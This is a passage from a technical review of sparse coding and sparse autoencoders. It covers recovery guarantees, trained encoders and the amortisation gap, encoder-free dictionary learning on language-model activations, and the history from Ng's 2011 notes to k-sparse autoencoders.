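√((m − n)/(n(m − 1)))

which here is 0.031. Even the best possible dictionary of this size therefore has a guarantee of (1 + 32)/2 = 16.5, which means at most 16 active atoms. For comparison, a synthetic test of sparse autoencoders by Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, uses the same dimensions with about 60. Their atoms are also random directions, which don't reach the Welch bound. Among 4.7 million pairs of random directions in this space, the closest pair will typically have a cosine near 0.19, and then the guarantee covers only three atoms.

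Noise weakens the guarantee further. If a code with k active atoms reproduces the input with an error of length δ, any sparsest code that is equally accurate differs from it by at most 2δ/√(1 − μ(2k − 1)). When the coherence μ is 0.031, this bound is about 3δ for ten active atoms and 11δ for sixteen. The corresponding theorem for basis pursuit with noise covers only half as many active atoms, eight in this case.

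### Why practice is better than the guarantee

Bruckstein and colleagues generated a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions and random sparse codes, then tested whether two algorithms could recover the codes. The dictionary's coherence was 0.424, so the theorem covers only codes with one active atom, but both algorithms recovered codes with up to 26.

The theorem is so pessimistic because it assumes that every pair of atoms overlaps as much as the worst pair does, and that all the overlaps push in the same direction. In the dictionary with 768 dimensions, let 60 atoms be active with coefficients of 1. If every overlap were 0.19 and had the same sign, an inactive atom would receive a false match of 11. But two random directions in this space typically overlap by only 0.036, with a random sign, and 60 such overlaps add up to about 0.28. (There are about 3,000 inactive atoms, so the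 unluckiest will still reach about 1, as much as a genuinely active atom. This is one reason to keep subtracting and recomputing instead of trusting the first set of matches.)

For random dictionaries and large problems, basis pursuit switches sharply from almost always succeeding to almost always failing as the number of active atoms grows. When there are far more atoms than dimensions, the switch comes near n/(2 log(m/n)) active atoms. The formula needs that condition. For the dictionary of 200 atoms, it gives 72, well above the 26 at which the algorithms still worked, so it would be unsafe to apply it to a dictionary with four atoms per dimension. However, 60 active atoms in 768 dimensions is only 8% of the dimensions, while recovery in the experiment succeeded at 26% with two atoms per dimension. On this evidence alone, I would expect sparse recovery to be possible in the larger dictionary.

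Candès and Tao introduced a stronger tool than coherence, the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has this property if the length of any weighted sum of up to k atoms, for some small k, is close to the length of its vector of coefficients. This rules out small sets of atoms that nearly cancel. Random dictionaries have the property with high probability, but checking a particular dictionary means going through every set of k atoms. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore propose checking only the combinations that occur in the data.

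### When the dictionary is unknown too

So far, the true dictionary has been given, but a learner has to find it from the inputs. Two kinds of theorem are relevant here, those proving that only one dictionary fits the data and those proving that a particular algorithm will find it.

Garfinkle and Hillar's 2019 theorem gives conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique. It assumes that no small set of the true atoms can be combined with nonzero weights to give zero, and that the data contain enough different codes on enough different combinations of atoms. Any other dictionary of the same size that represents the data equally sparsely must then contain the same atoms, apart from their order and scale, and small noise leads only to small errors. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the dictionary.

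Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend uniqueness to alternative dictionaries of other sizes. If the true dictionary needs at most K atoms per input, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use at least 2K atoms for some inputs. In their example, a person who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk invents the word "sidewalktree" for the two. The word shortens descriptions until a tree appears alone, and then the person needs a second word to subtract the sidewalk.

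This result requires the possible inputs to include a rich variety of codes for every set of K atoms. With 3,072 atoms and 60 active at a time, there are about 10¹²⁷ such sets, so no body of text could contain an example of each. If two atoms always appear together in the data, no learner can separate them.

Agarwal and co-authors proved in 2016 that alternately updating the codes and the atoms can recover an overcomplete dictionary, given enough samples and a starting point already close to the true dictionary, as Choi and colleagues summarize the result. Arora and co-authors (2015) also assume that atoms overlap little and that active sets are chosen at random. Their limit on the number of active atoms grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, which is about 28 for 768 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without such assumptions, learning a dictionary is computationally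 hard in general, and finding sparse codes is hard even when the dictionary is known.

Even a perfectly recovered dictionary doesn't uniquely determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder can be replaced by another encoder that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs. The three codes for (3, 1) are a small example of this problem. If two training runs learn the same atoms, one still has to check whether those atoms are active on the same inputs.

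All these recovery theorems assume that the data came from a sparse dictionary. Dorrell makes the same point about much of the literature, and instead studies what any optimal dictionary must look like, whatever the data. The assumption matters because a learner returns atoms even when the data did not come from a sparse dictionary. Suppose the inputs are scattered evenly around a circle, with no preferred directions. A learner with eight atoms will still find eight directions and describe every point with a few of them. Rotating all eight by ten degrees gives an equally good dictionary, so neither is the true one. Reconstruction error and sparsity can't reveal this, because both dictionaries score equally well on them.

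## Why was the search for each code replaced by a trained encoder?

Basis pursuit, ISTA and feature-sign search all run a new optimization for every input, and solving one input doesn't make the next any faster. A system that recognizes objects in photographs may need a code for the patch at every position, or 16,384 patches for an image with 128 × 128 positions. Even feature-sign search, at 2.2 seconds per 100 patches, would take six minutes for that image.

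The alternative is to train a function that predicts the code. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each new input needs only one pass through the function. Statisticians call this amortized inference.

### Learning to predict the code

Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, trained an encoder and a dictionary together, but kept a short search during training. For an input x and code z, they minimized

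½‖z − Wx‖² + ½‖x − Dz̄‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the code z and the encoder's prediction Wx. The second is the reconstruction error, where z̄ is the code after a steep S-shaped function has pushed most of its values close to zero. For each patch, the algorithm starts from the encoder's prediction, adjusts z by gradient descent to lower the sum, and then makes a small change to W and D. As the encoder improves, the search starts closer to the final code. After the first few thousand patches, the search needed only four steps on average. Once training is finished, the encoder computes codes without a search. The system learned 200 filters from 100,000 patches in less than half an hour.

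Ranzato and colleagues report that training the same system as an ordinary autoencoder, without the search, failed. The S-shaped function is nearly flat for most values, so almost no gradient passed through it to the encoder.

Two years later, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, replaced the S-shaped function with the usual L1 penalty. Their method, predictive sparse decomposition, has a loss with three terms:

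‖x − Da‖² + λ · L1(a) + α‖a − F(x)‖²

where F(x) = G tanh(Wx + c)

The first two terms are ordinary sparse coding. The third term pulls the code a towards the encoder's prediction F(x). The function tanh squeezes each weighted sum into the range from −1 to 1, and G rescales each unit's output.

The weight α connects two methods that look quite different. If α is zero, the encoder has no influence on the codes, and the method is close to Olshausen and Field's 1996 algorithm. If α grows without limit, the code has to equal the encoder's prediction, so no search is needed and the method becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on its hidden layer. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used α = 1. They also tried the pure autoencoder and found that it worked well when the code was about as long as the input, but that a finite α gave better features for highly overcomplete codes. They didn't publish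 the figures. The finding raises a doubt about later work, because dictionaries for language models are usually highly overcomplete and usually come from pure autoencoders.

### Fast codes, but not accurate ones

With 64 atoms, the encoder was more than 100 times faster than feature-sign search, and more than 800 times faster at the sparsity level that gave the best recognition. On Caltech 101, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show, a classifier using the encoder's codes and trained on 30 images per class got 53% right. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report that this was more accurate than using exact codes of the same sparsity, but note that differences within 1% are not statistically significant.

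The encoder's codes were nevertheless poor copies of the exact ones. The signal-to-noise ratio between the two was 3.1 decibels, so the squared error was about half the squared size of the exact codes. Recognition didn't suffer, possibly because the encoder's codes were more stable. On a test video, the encoder's units switched between positive, zero and negative from one frame to the next less often than the exact code's units did.

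Recognition only requires codes that distinguish different objects, so there was no reason in the 2008 experiments to test whether the right atoms were active. The right atoms do need to be active when someone wants to use the code to find out which parts an input contains.

### What a single pass cannot do

Suppose we keep only two atoms from the earlier example, the horizontal (1, 0) and the diagonal (0.707, 0.707), and the encoder uses them as its weights.

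| Input | Match with horizontal | Match with diagonal | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 4.24 | 4.24 diagonal |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.12 | 3 horizontal |

For (3, 3), the single pass activates both units and reconstructs the input as (6, 3). Optimization makes the atoms compete, so it keeps only the diagonal. A higher threshold can't fix the single pass, because the horizontal unit computes 3 for both inputs when it should be inactive for (3, 3) and active for the other input.

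This competition is called explaining away. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof gives no direct evidence about the sprinkler.

A trained encoder can use weights that differ from the atoms. With weights of (1, −1), the horizontal unit correctly computes 0 for (3, 3) and 3 for (3, 0), and weights of (0, 1.41) give the diagonal unit correct values too. So training can solve the problem when there are two atoms and the inputs are clean.

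The encoder can't match the search once the vertical atom joins the dictionary. The diagonal unit should now output zero for (3, 0), where the horizontal atom is enough, and for (0, 3), where the vertical atom is enough, so its weighted sum can't be above zero for either input. But (1.5, 1.5) is halfway between them, so the unit's sum there is the average of the other two and can't be above zero either. Whatever its weights and constant, the unit therefore outputs zero for (1.5, 1.5), where it should output 2.12.

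O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove in general that an encoder with one linear map and a ReLU cannot get every code right if the dictionary is overcomplete and at least two atoms can be active together. Suppose it could. When atoms 1 and 2 are both active, unit 1's weighted sum is atom 1's contribution plus atom 2's. This sum must equal atom 1's coefficient whether or not atom 2 is active, so atom 2 must contribute nothing. The same holds for every other pair, so each unit must respond only to its own atom. That requires as many dimensions as there are atoms, but an overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than dimensions.

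The theorem concerns perfect recovery of every possible code, not the size or frequency of errors. O'Neill and colleagues point to earlier proofs that a simple encoder close to the true dictionary can recover most random codes correctly. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result for noisy inputs whose parts are either present or absent. If even two atoms overlap, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that one of them is present. Their result doesn't cover TopK encoders, which keep only the k largest values, because whether a unit stays active depends on all the others.

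### Unrolling the search

The ISTA update from the previous section can be rearranged as

a ← shrink(tDᵀx + (I − tDᵀD)a, tλ)

where I is the identity matrix. Starting from a = 0, the first step takes a weighted sum of the input for each unit and applies a threshold, which is all that a one-pass encoder does. The competition only begins at the second step, when the matrix DᵀD, which holds the overlaps between atoms, lets active units reduce the values of others.

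Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, turned these steps into the layers of a network. Their learned ISTA, or LISTA, applies

a ← shrink(Wx + Sa, θ)

for a small fixed number of rounds, and training sets W, S and the thresholds θ so that the result comes close to the optimal code. The matrix S brings back an approximate form of explaining away. Gregor and LeCun applied the same idea to coordinate descent, another search method, and got equally accurate codes with a tenth of the computation.

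This saving is possible because ISTA and FISTA are general methods. Moreau and Bruna (2016) note that both are optimal within their class of algorithms but do not use the structure of the particular problem or information about which inputs are likely. A trained network only has to handle one dictionary and inputs like those it was trained on, so its codes may get worse on unfamiliar inputs, whereas a search computes each code from scratch.

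In slides from the same year, LeCun (2010) listed both designs for predictive sparse decomposition, calling the one-pass encoder "simple" and the recurrent one "sophisticated". Researchers who later trained sparse autoencoders on language models mostly used the one-pass encoder.

### How large is the gap?

The amortisation gap is how much worse the codes are when an encoder predicts them instead of optimising each one separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

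O'Neill and colleagues measured the encoder's share of the error by training encoders directly on the true codes of synthetic data, without a dictionary. The data had 16 possible parts, three of them active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They scored each encoder by the average correlation between true and predicted coefficients. Adding a wide hidden layer raised this score by about 0.1, and by slightly more with 1,000 parts in 200 dimensions. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, per-input sparse coding scored over 10% higher than either kind of encoder.

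O'Neill and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. For each method, GPT-4o described 500 latents based on the texts that activated them most, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which other texts would activate that latent. The median score was about 0.6 for both the standard autoencoder and per-input coding, and 0.83 for the autoencoder with a hidden layer in its encoder. These results support using a better encoder, but not returning to a search for each code. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the weak result for per-input coding to their implementation, which they hadn't tuned for this scale, and they don't explain why the hidden-layer encoder scored so high.

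Choi and colleagues used synthetic data to separate the two sources of error. They trained ordinary ReLU autoencoders, froze the dictionaries, and recomputed the codes with FISTA. In the table, the dictionary match is the average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms, and the last two columns give the correlation between learned and true coefficients.

| Atoms | Dictionary match | Encoder's codes | Recomputed codes |
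|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |

With 3,072 atoms, the autoencoder had learned a nearly correct dictionary, and most of the remaining error came from its encoder. With 12,288 atoms, the dictionary was mostly wrong, so better codes barely helped. TopK autoencoders followed the same pattern. Recomputing the codes raised their score from 0.862 to 0.947 for the smallest dictionary but left it at 0.023 for the largest.

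### The return to per-input coding

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) come close to concluding that the encoder hardly matters, because the dictionary is the larger problem. They tested whether codes still worked when familiar parts appeared in combinations that were missing from the training data. When FISTA used the true dictionary, a classifier using its codes was right about 97% of the time, even with 10,000 possible parts. FISTA with an autoencoder's dictionary was no real improvement on the autoencoder itself.

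They also used FISTA throughout training, to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. With 100 parts in 47 dimensions, the correlation with the true coefficients reached about 0.98 after 1,000 training examples, while the correlation for autoencoders stayed much lower regardless of the amount of data. But the method stopped working well as the dictionary grew. At 5,000 parts, the learned atoms had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and at 10,000 parts the correlation dropped to about 0.3.

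Training links the two problems, because each update to the atoms depends on the current codes. An encoder that activates the horizontal atom for (3, 3) also sends that atom a correction it shouldn't get. Choi and colleagues suspected that such errors are one reason why two autoencoders trained on the same data, from different random starting points, learn different dictionaries. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each batch of inputs, it

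1. finds non-negative codes with FISTA;
2. refits the coefficients of the active atoms without the L1 penalty, to undo shrinkage;
3. updates the dictionary with these codes held fixed, and with a penalty on atoms that are active together and point in similar directions.

ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those with 12,288 atoms. Tests on Pythia-160M, a small language model, suggest why plain per-input coding had failed at this size. Without refitting or the similarity penalty, 9,767 of 12,288 atoms never became active. Refitting revived all of them, but 3,191 atoms were then near-copies of others. Adding the similarity penalty removed the copies.

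Real activations come without a true dictionary to check against, so Choi and colleagues compared runs from different starting points on two image models and two small language models. Matched atoms from two ConSDL runs had an average cosine of 0.84, and their coefficients had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six kinds of autoencoder, which is the comparison the paper highlights, and 1.9% and 13.3% above the best autoencoder on each measure. So ConSDL's atoms are hardly more repeatable than the best autoencoder's, and the clearer gain is in the repeatability of when they activate. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the atoms are correct, although agreement and correctness were closely related in the synthetic data. When classifiers could use only one or five latents, ConSDL did about as well as the autoencoders.

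Vafaii and colleagues, who include Bruno Olshausen, tested BeFOND, another method without an encoder, on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model from Google. BeFOND searches for each code and speeds up learning for atoms that are rarely active. With 524,288 atoms, classifiers using a single latent were 78.9% accurate, compared with 77.4% for the best autoencoder trained on the same amount of text. A second method that searched for each code but trained its dictionary with a standard optimizer reached 75.1%. Searching is therefore not enough by itself to beat the best autoencoder, and some of BeFOND's advantage probably comes from how it updates the atoms.

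### The case for the simple encoder

The simple encoder needs far less computation than a search. One step of FISTA takes about as much computation as an autoencoder needs to encode and decode an input, so a search of 100 steps takes about 100 times as much for each of the hundreds of millions of tokens in a typical training run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that ConSDL takes more computation to train than an autoencoder, and they didn't try it on models with billions of parameters. BeFOND also takes more computation per token, but it may need far fewer tokens. After training on about 6 million, it matched the single-latent test results of autoencoders that Google had trained on 8 billion.

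Another argument against a more powerful search is that it might extract features that the transformer itself doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues report that Bricken and co-authors kept the encoder simple in 2023 for this reason. An MLP block reads the residual stream much as the encoder does, by taking weighted sums and applying a function such as ReLU. A single MLP block probably can't read a feature that takes 100 steps of search to find.

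In theory, search can recover many more features than a linear read-out can. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million features with 100 active at once. Search could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear read-out would need about 20,000. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions lies between the two, so it could hold features that search would find but a linear read-out would miss. Nobody has shown whether language models store features this way.

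O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations are the product of many rounds of attention and MLP computation, so limiting the encoder to one step is too strict. Their descriptions of GPT-2 latents aren't enough to settle the question, because that requires interventions. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, Vafaii and colleagues edited latents to try to change one fact about an entity in the model's answers without changing others. BeFOND, which searches for each code, scored 0.827, and the best autoencoder trained on the same amount of text scored 0.748. This suggests that at least some directions found by searching affect the model's output, and do so more selectively than the autoencoder's.

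## What was Ng's 2011 sparse autoencoder, and what was it used for?

Ng's *Sparse autoencoder* is a set of lecture notes for CS294A, a Stanford course. Later papers often cite it as "Ng et al., 2011", but Ng is the only named author. He was teaching the method, not presenting it as new, and more than half of the 19 pages explain ordinary neural networks and how to train them. Ng wrote that in computer vision, the basic method could not compete on its own with the best hand-designed features, although more sophisticated versions sometimes could.

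The sparsity penalty in Ng's notes controls how active each unit is on average over the whole dataset, rather than how many units are active for any one input. This is an important difference from the autoencoders that researchers now train on language models.

### A target firing rate

This kind of penalty was already a few years old. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, used it in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with visible units that hold the data and hidden units that are either on or off. Training adjusts the weights to make the data more probable under the network. These networks tend to learn codes in which many hidden units are on at once, so Lee and colleagues added the penalty

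λ Σⱼ (p − average activation of unit j)²

with p set to 0.02 or 0.05. They compared p to the firing rate of a neuron, which the penalty keeps at a fixed low level.

Lee and colleagues trained 400 hidden units on 100,000 patches of natural images, and the units became edge detectors like those in V1. A second layer of 200 units, trained on the outputs of the first, learned contours, corners and junctions. They compared this layer with recordings from V2, the next visual area, in macaque monkeys. About 22% of the monkeys' neurons responded most strongly to two edges meeting at between 60 and 120 degrees. In the model, the sparsity penalty raised this share from 2% to 17%.

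### The cost function

In Ng's autoencoder, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum z of the pixels plus a constant, and applies the sigmoid function

f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The output always lies between 0 and 1. A unit counts as active when its output is close to 1 and inactive when it is close to 0. The output layer applies the sigmoid again, so the pixels also have to lie between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

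average of ½‖x̂ − x‖² + (λ/2) · (sum of squared weights) + β Σⱼ KL(ρ‖ρ̂ⱼ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, where x̂ is the network's output. The second is weight decay, which keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting. (Here λ is the strength of weight decay, not of the L1 penalty as before.) The last term is the sparsity penalty, multiplied by β. It compares ρ, the target activation, with ρ̂ⱼ, the average output of hidden unit j over the training set. Ng suggests a target of about 0.05.

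KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are those of two biased coins, one landing heads with probability ρ and the other with probability ρ̂:

KL(ρ‖ρ̂) = ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

If the target is 0.05 and a unit's measured average is 0.2, the penalty is 0.05 × log(0.25) + 0.95 × log(1.1875), which is −0.069 + 0.163 = 0.094. Ng says that many other penalties would also give reasonable results.

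The network learns by backpropagation, which works out how much each unit contributed to the error. For a hidden unit, the usual calculation adds up the error terms δⱼ of the output units it feeds, weighted by its connections Wⱼᵢ to them, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the sigmoid, f′(zᵢ). The sparsity penalty adds one term inside the brackets:

δᵢ = [Σⱼ Wⱼᵢδⱼ + β(−ρ/ρ̂ᵢ + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ᵢ))] · f′(zᵢ)

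With a target of 0.05 and β = 1, the new term for an average of 0.2 is −0.25 + 1.1875, or about 0.94. Because it is positive, gradient descent lowers the unit's output. The table gives the penalty and this gradient term for other averages, with the same target and β.

| Average activation | Penalty | Gradient term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.148 | −49.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | −4.04 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
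| 0.2 | 0.094 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 1.80 |

The penalty pushes quiet units up as well as busy units down. During training, its derivative of −49 is multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, which is small for a quiet unit. If a unit has the same output a on every input, the slope is a(1 − a), and the product simplifies to β(a − ρ). A unit stuck near zero therefore gets a steady upward push of about 0.05β. With a squared penalty like the one from 2007, the product would be 2β(a − ρ)a(1 − a), which vanishes as a approaches zero.

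In principle, this protects the network against dead latents, units that never activate. An L1 penalty does not, because it only pushes activations down. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every input, its slope is also zero on those inputs, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error either.

The drawback is that a unit's average can't be computed until the network has processed the whole training set. Ng's students had to run every example through the network once before they could backpropagate any of them. If the data didn't fit in memory, they had to run each example through twice. Lee and colleagues estimated the averages from small batches, which gives a biased gradient, so they used the penalty to adjust only the units' constants, not their weights. An L1 penalty is easier to use on large datasets because it can be computed for each input separately.

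### The edge detectors

Ng demonstrated the method with 100 hidden units and 10 × 10 pixel patches from natural images. He first whitened the patches, which makes neighbouring pixels less correlated.

To see what a unit had learned, he asked which input would activate it most. Without a limit on the input, the answer would be an infinitely bright image, so he considered only inputs of length one or less. The sigmoid always rises with the weighted sum, so the best input is the one that points in the same direction as the unit's weights:

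xⱼ = Wᵢⱼ / √(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²)

For example, with two pixels and weights of 3 and 4, the best input is (0.6, 0.8). Displayed as images, the 100 best inputs showed edges at different positions and angles. These images show the encoder's weights, not the atoms.

The demonstration does not measure reconstruction error or sparsity. The edges are also weak evidence for this particular method, because a different method produces similar ones. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) ran K-means, a simple algorithm that sorts patches into groups and represents each group by its average, on whitened patches. The averages were sharply localized edges, very similar to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

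### What the penalty leaves open

A hidden unit that outputs 0.05 on every input has the same average output, 0.05, as one that outputs 1 on 5% of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Both therefore have a penalty of zero, although only the second is sparse in the ordinary sense.

Ng reasons that a unit with such a low average must be close to 0 most of the time. This is right, because outputs can't be negative, so at most 10% of them can reach 0.5. But outputs close to 0 can still carry information. If a unit has small weights and a constant of −2.94, its output stays near 0.05, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line with a slope of 0.0475. A network of 100 such units could pass on 100 pixels almost unchanged, with every unit in use on every input, if the decoder multiplied the tiny variations by about 21 (ignoring the sigmoid in the output layer). The sparsity penalty would stay near zero.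 Only weight decay discourages this solution, by penalizing the large decoder weights, so its role in this design goes beyond preventing overfitting.

The units can also coordinate badly. All 100 could output 1 on the same 5% of inputs and 0 on the others, and each would meet its target. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, use the name "lifetime sparsity" for a penalty on each unit's average over the data, and point out that it doesn't guarantee a sparse code for each input. (They credit the KL version to the 2007 paper, whose formula actually uses the squared difference.)

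A sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, is 100 for every input and can't show how sparse these codes are. The table compares the 2011 example with a typical 2023 sparse autoencoder for a language model.

| | Ng's example, 2011 | Language-model SAE, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whitened 10 × 10 image patches | Activations from one place in a language model |
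| Activation function | Sigmoid, never exactly zero | ReLU, zero for most units |
| Sparsity penalty | KL penalty on each unit's average over the dataset | L1 penalty on each input's code |
| Limit on weights | Weight decay | Atoms of length one |
| Reconstruction | Sigmoid of a weighted sum | Weighted sum of atoms plus an offset |
| Width | 100 units for 100 pixels | Usually several times the input's length, or more |
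| Purpose | Better inputs for supervised learning | Explaining what the model represents |

### Features for classifiers

Ng opens his notes with the purpose listed in the last row. Supervised learning worked well if it had good input features, but researchers were spending years designing them by hand for images, sound and text. An algorithm that learned features from unlabelled data could replace that work, so the natural test was to train a classifier on the learned features and count its errors.

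Coates and colleagues ran this test on several algorithms. They learned 1,600 features from 6 × 6 pixel patches, computed the features at every position in an image, and added up each feature's values within each quarter of the image. A linear classifier then used these sums to predict the label. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, and NORB, which has photographs of toys in five.

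| Learning algorithm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NORB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| K-means, nearest group only | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| K-means, graded | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| K-means, graded, 4,000 features | 79.6% | 97.2% |

In the graded version, a feature is zero if the patch is further than average from that group's centre, and grows as the patch gets closer. This version beat the sparse autoencoder on both datasets and had nothing to tune, while the autoencoder needed a search over settings such as the weight decay and the target activation. The graded version leaves about half of its features active. The nearest-group version is sparser, with exactly one active feature, but it did much worse on CIFAR-10.

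Simple setup choices often mattered more than the algorithm. Computing features at every second position instead of every position lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 3 percentage points, and using every fourth position lowered it by at least 5.

### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

A good score could come from a good dictionary or from a good way of computing codes with it. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated these two effects by training dictionaries with one method and computing codes with another. They included two dictionaries that required no training, one made of random noise and one of randomly chosen image patches.

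The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, using the best settings for each combination. In the "own encoder" column, each dictionary uses its usual encoder, which for the sparse autoencoder is the sigmoid. The "threshold" encoder multiplies the input by each atom and by the atom's negative, subtracts a fixed constant from each result, and replaces negative values with zero.

| Dictionary | Own encoder | Sparse coding | Threshold |
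|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random patches | 76.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8% | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Sparse coding | 77.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, 10 atoms | 75.3% | 79.0% | 79.4% |

Sparse coding beats the sparse autoencoder by 3.1 points when each uses its own encoder, but by only 1.8 points when both dictionaries use the threshold. Random patches do better than the sparse autoencoder's dictionary in every column. On the separate test images, random patches with the threshold reached 79.1%, while sparse coding with its own dictionary reached 78.8%.

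Coates and Ng conclude that the dictionary only has to cover the input space roughly, so that a few atoms lie near any patch. Their dictionaries had 1,600 atoms in 108 dimensions, and they expected learning to matter more with fewer atoms.

The result weakens classification accuracy as evidence that a dictionary has found the true parts of its inputs. A classifier can use 1,600 randomly chosen patches about as well as a trained dictionary, even though each patch is an arbitrary piece of one photograph and nobody would claim that photographs are made of these patches.

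Sparse coding was still the better encoder when labels were scarce. On Caltech 101, with 30 labelled images per class and a dictionary trained by sparse coding, the sparse coding encoder reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for the threshold. Coates and Ng closed about half of this gap, reaching 70.1%, by adjusting the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 values were non-zero.

### Keeping the k largest

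Makhzani and Frey built an autoencoder around such a rule. Their k-sparse autoencoder computes the match between the input and every atom, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the input from those k values, and backpropagation adjusts only the corresponding units. The method has no sparsity penalty, so the researcher chooses the number of active units directly instead of searching for a penalty weight that produces it. TopK autoencoders for language models now use the same idea.

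A fixed threshold failed on the inputs (3, 3) and (3, 0) in the previous section. Under this rule with k = 1, the autoencoder picks the diagonal atom for the first input and the horizontal atom for the second, and reconstructs both perfectly. With k = 2, it has to add one of the axis atoms to the code for (3, 3), and the reconstruction overshoots again.

Makhzani and Frey prove that the k largest matches belong to the right atoms if

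kμ ≤ (smallest active coefficient) / (2 × largest active coefficient)

where μ is again the largest overlap between any two atoms. If μ is 0.031 and all active coefficients are equal, the guarantee covers 16 active atoms. If the smallest coefficient is a fifth of the largest, it covers only three. They argue that a trained dictionary must satisfy a condition of this kind, because the autoencoder finds the right atoms once its reconstruction error is low. That doesn't follow. A low error shows that the chosen atoms can rebuild the input, but other atoms might have produced it.

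Makhzani and Frey also had a problem with dead units. With a small k, a few units were among the k largest early in training and kept improving, while the others were never among them and so never changed. To train every unit, they started with k = 100 and lowered it gradually to the final value, such as 15, over the first half of training.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they trained 1,000 hidden units and then a classifier on the codes. The error rate was 1.54% with k = 40, 1.35% with k = 25 and 2.10% with k = 10, compared with 1.60% for the best competing autoencoder. With large k the atoms were small local marks, and with smaller k they became longer strokes. At k = 10 they were too global to divide a digit into parts. So a sparser code isn't always a better description, and the right k depends on the data. The classifier also worked best with a denser code than the one used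 in training. When k was 25 in training, it worked best with the 75 largest values.

### A network with a billion connections

Most networks trained on unlabelled images had learned to detect only edges and other simple patterns. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato, Ng and colleagues (2011) suspected that the networks and datasets had been too small. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days.

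They call the network a sparse autoencoder, but its penalty differs from the one in the lecture notes. The network groups neighbouring units and takes the square root of the sum of their squared outputs, and the penalty adds up these values for each image. If every group contained a single unit, this would be almost the same as an L1 penalty, so in this respect the network is closer to later sparse autoencoders than to Ng's.

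Le and colleagues then looked for a unit that could detect faces, although they had trained the network on unlabeled images. The best unit separated faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When they retrained the network without the images that had detectable faces, the best unit scored only 72.5%, which is good evidence that the original network had learned about faces from the data. The 81.7% is probably somewhat too high, since they chose the unit and its threshold on the same images they used to measure its accuracy. They chose the best simple filter the same way, though, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than the 81.7% figure alone.

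The researchers started with a concept and searched for a unit that matched it. They found similar detectors for cat faces and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%. But this method reveals little about what the network's other units represent, which anyone trying to explain a network needs to know.

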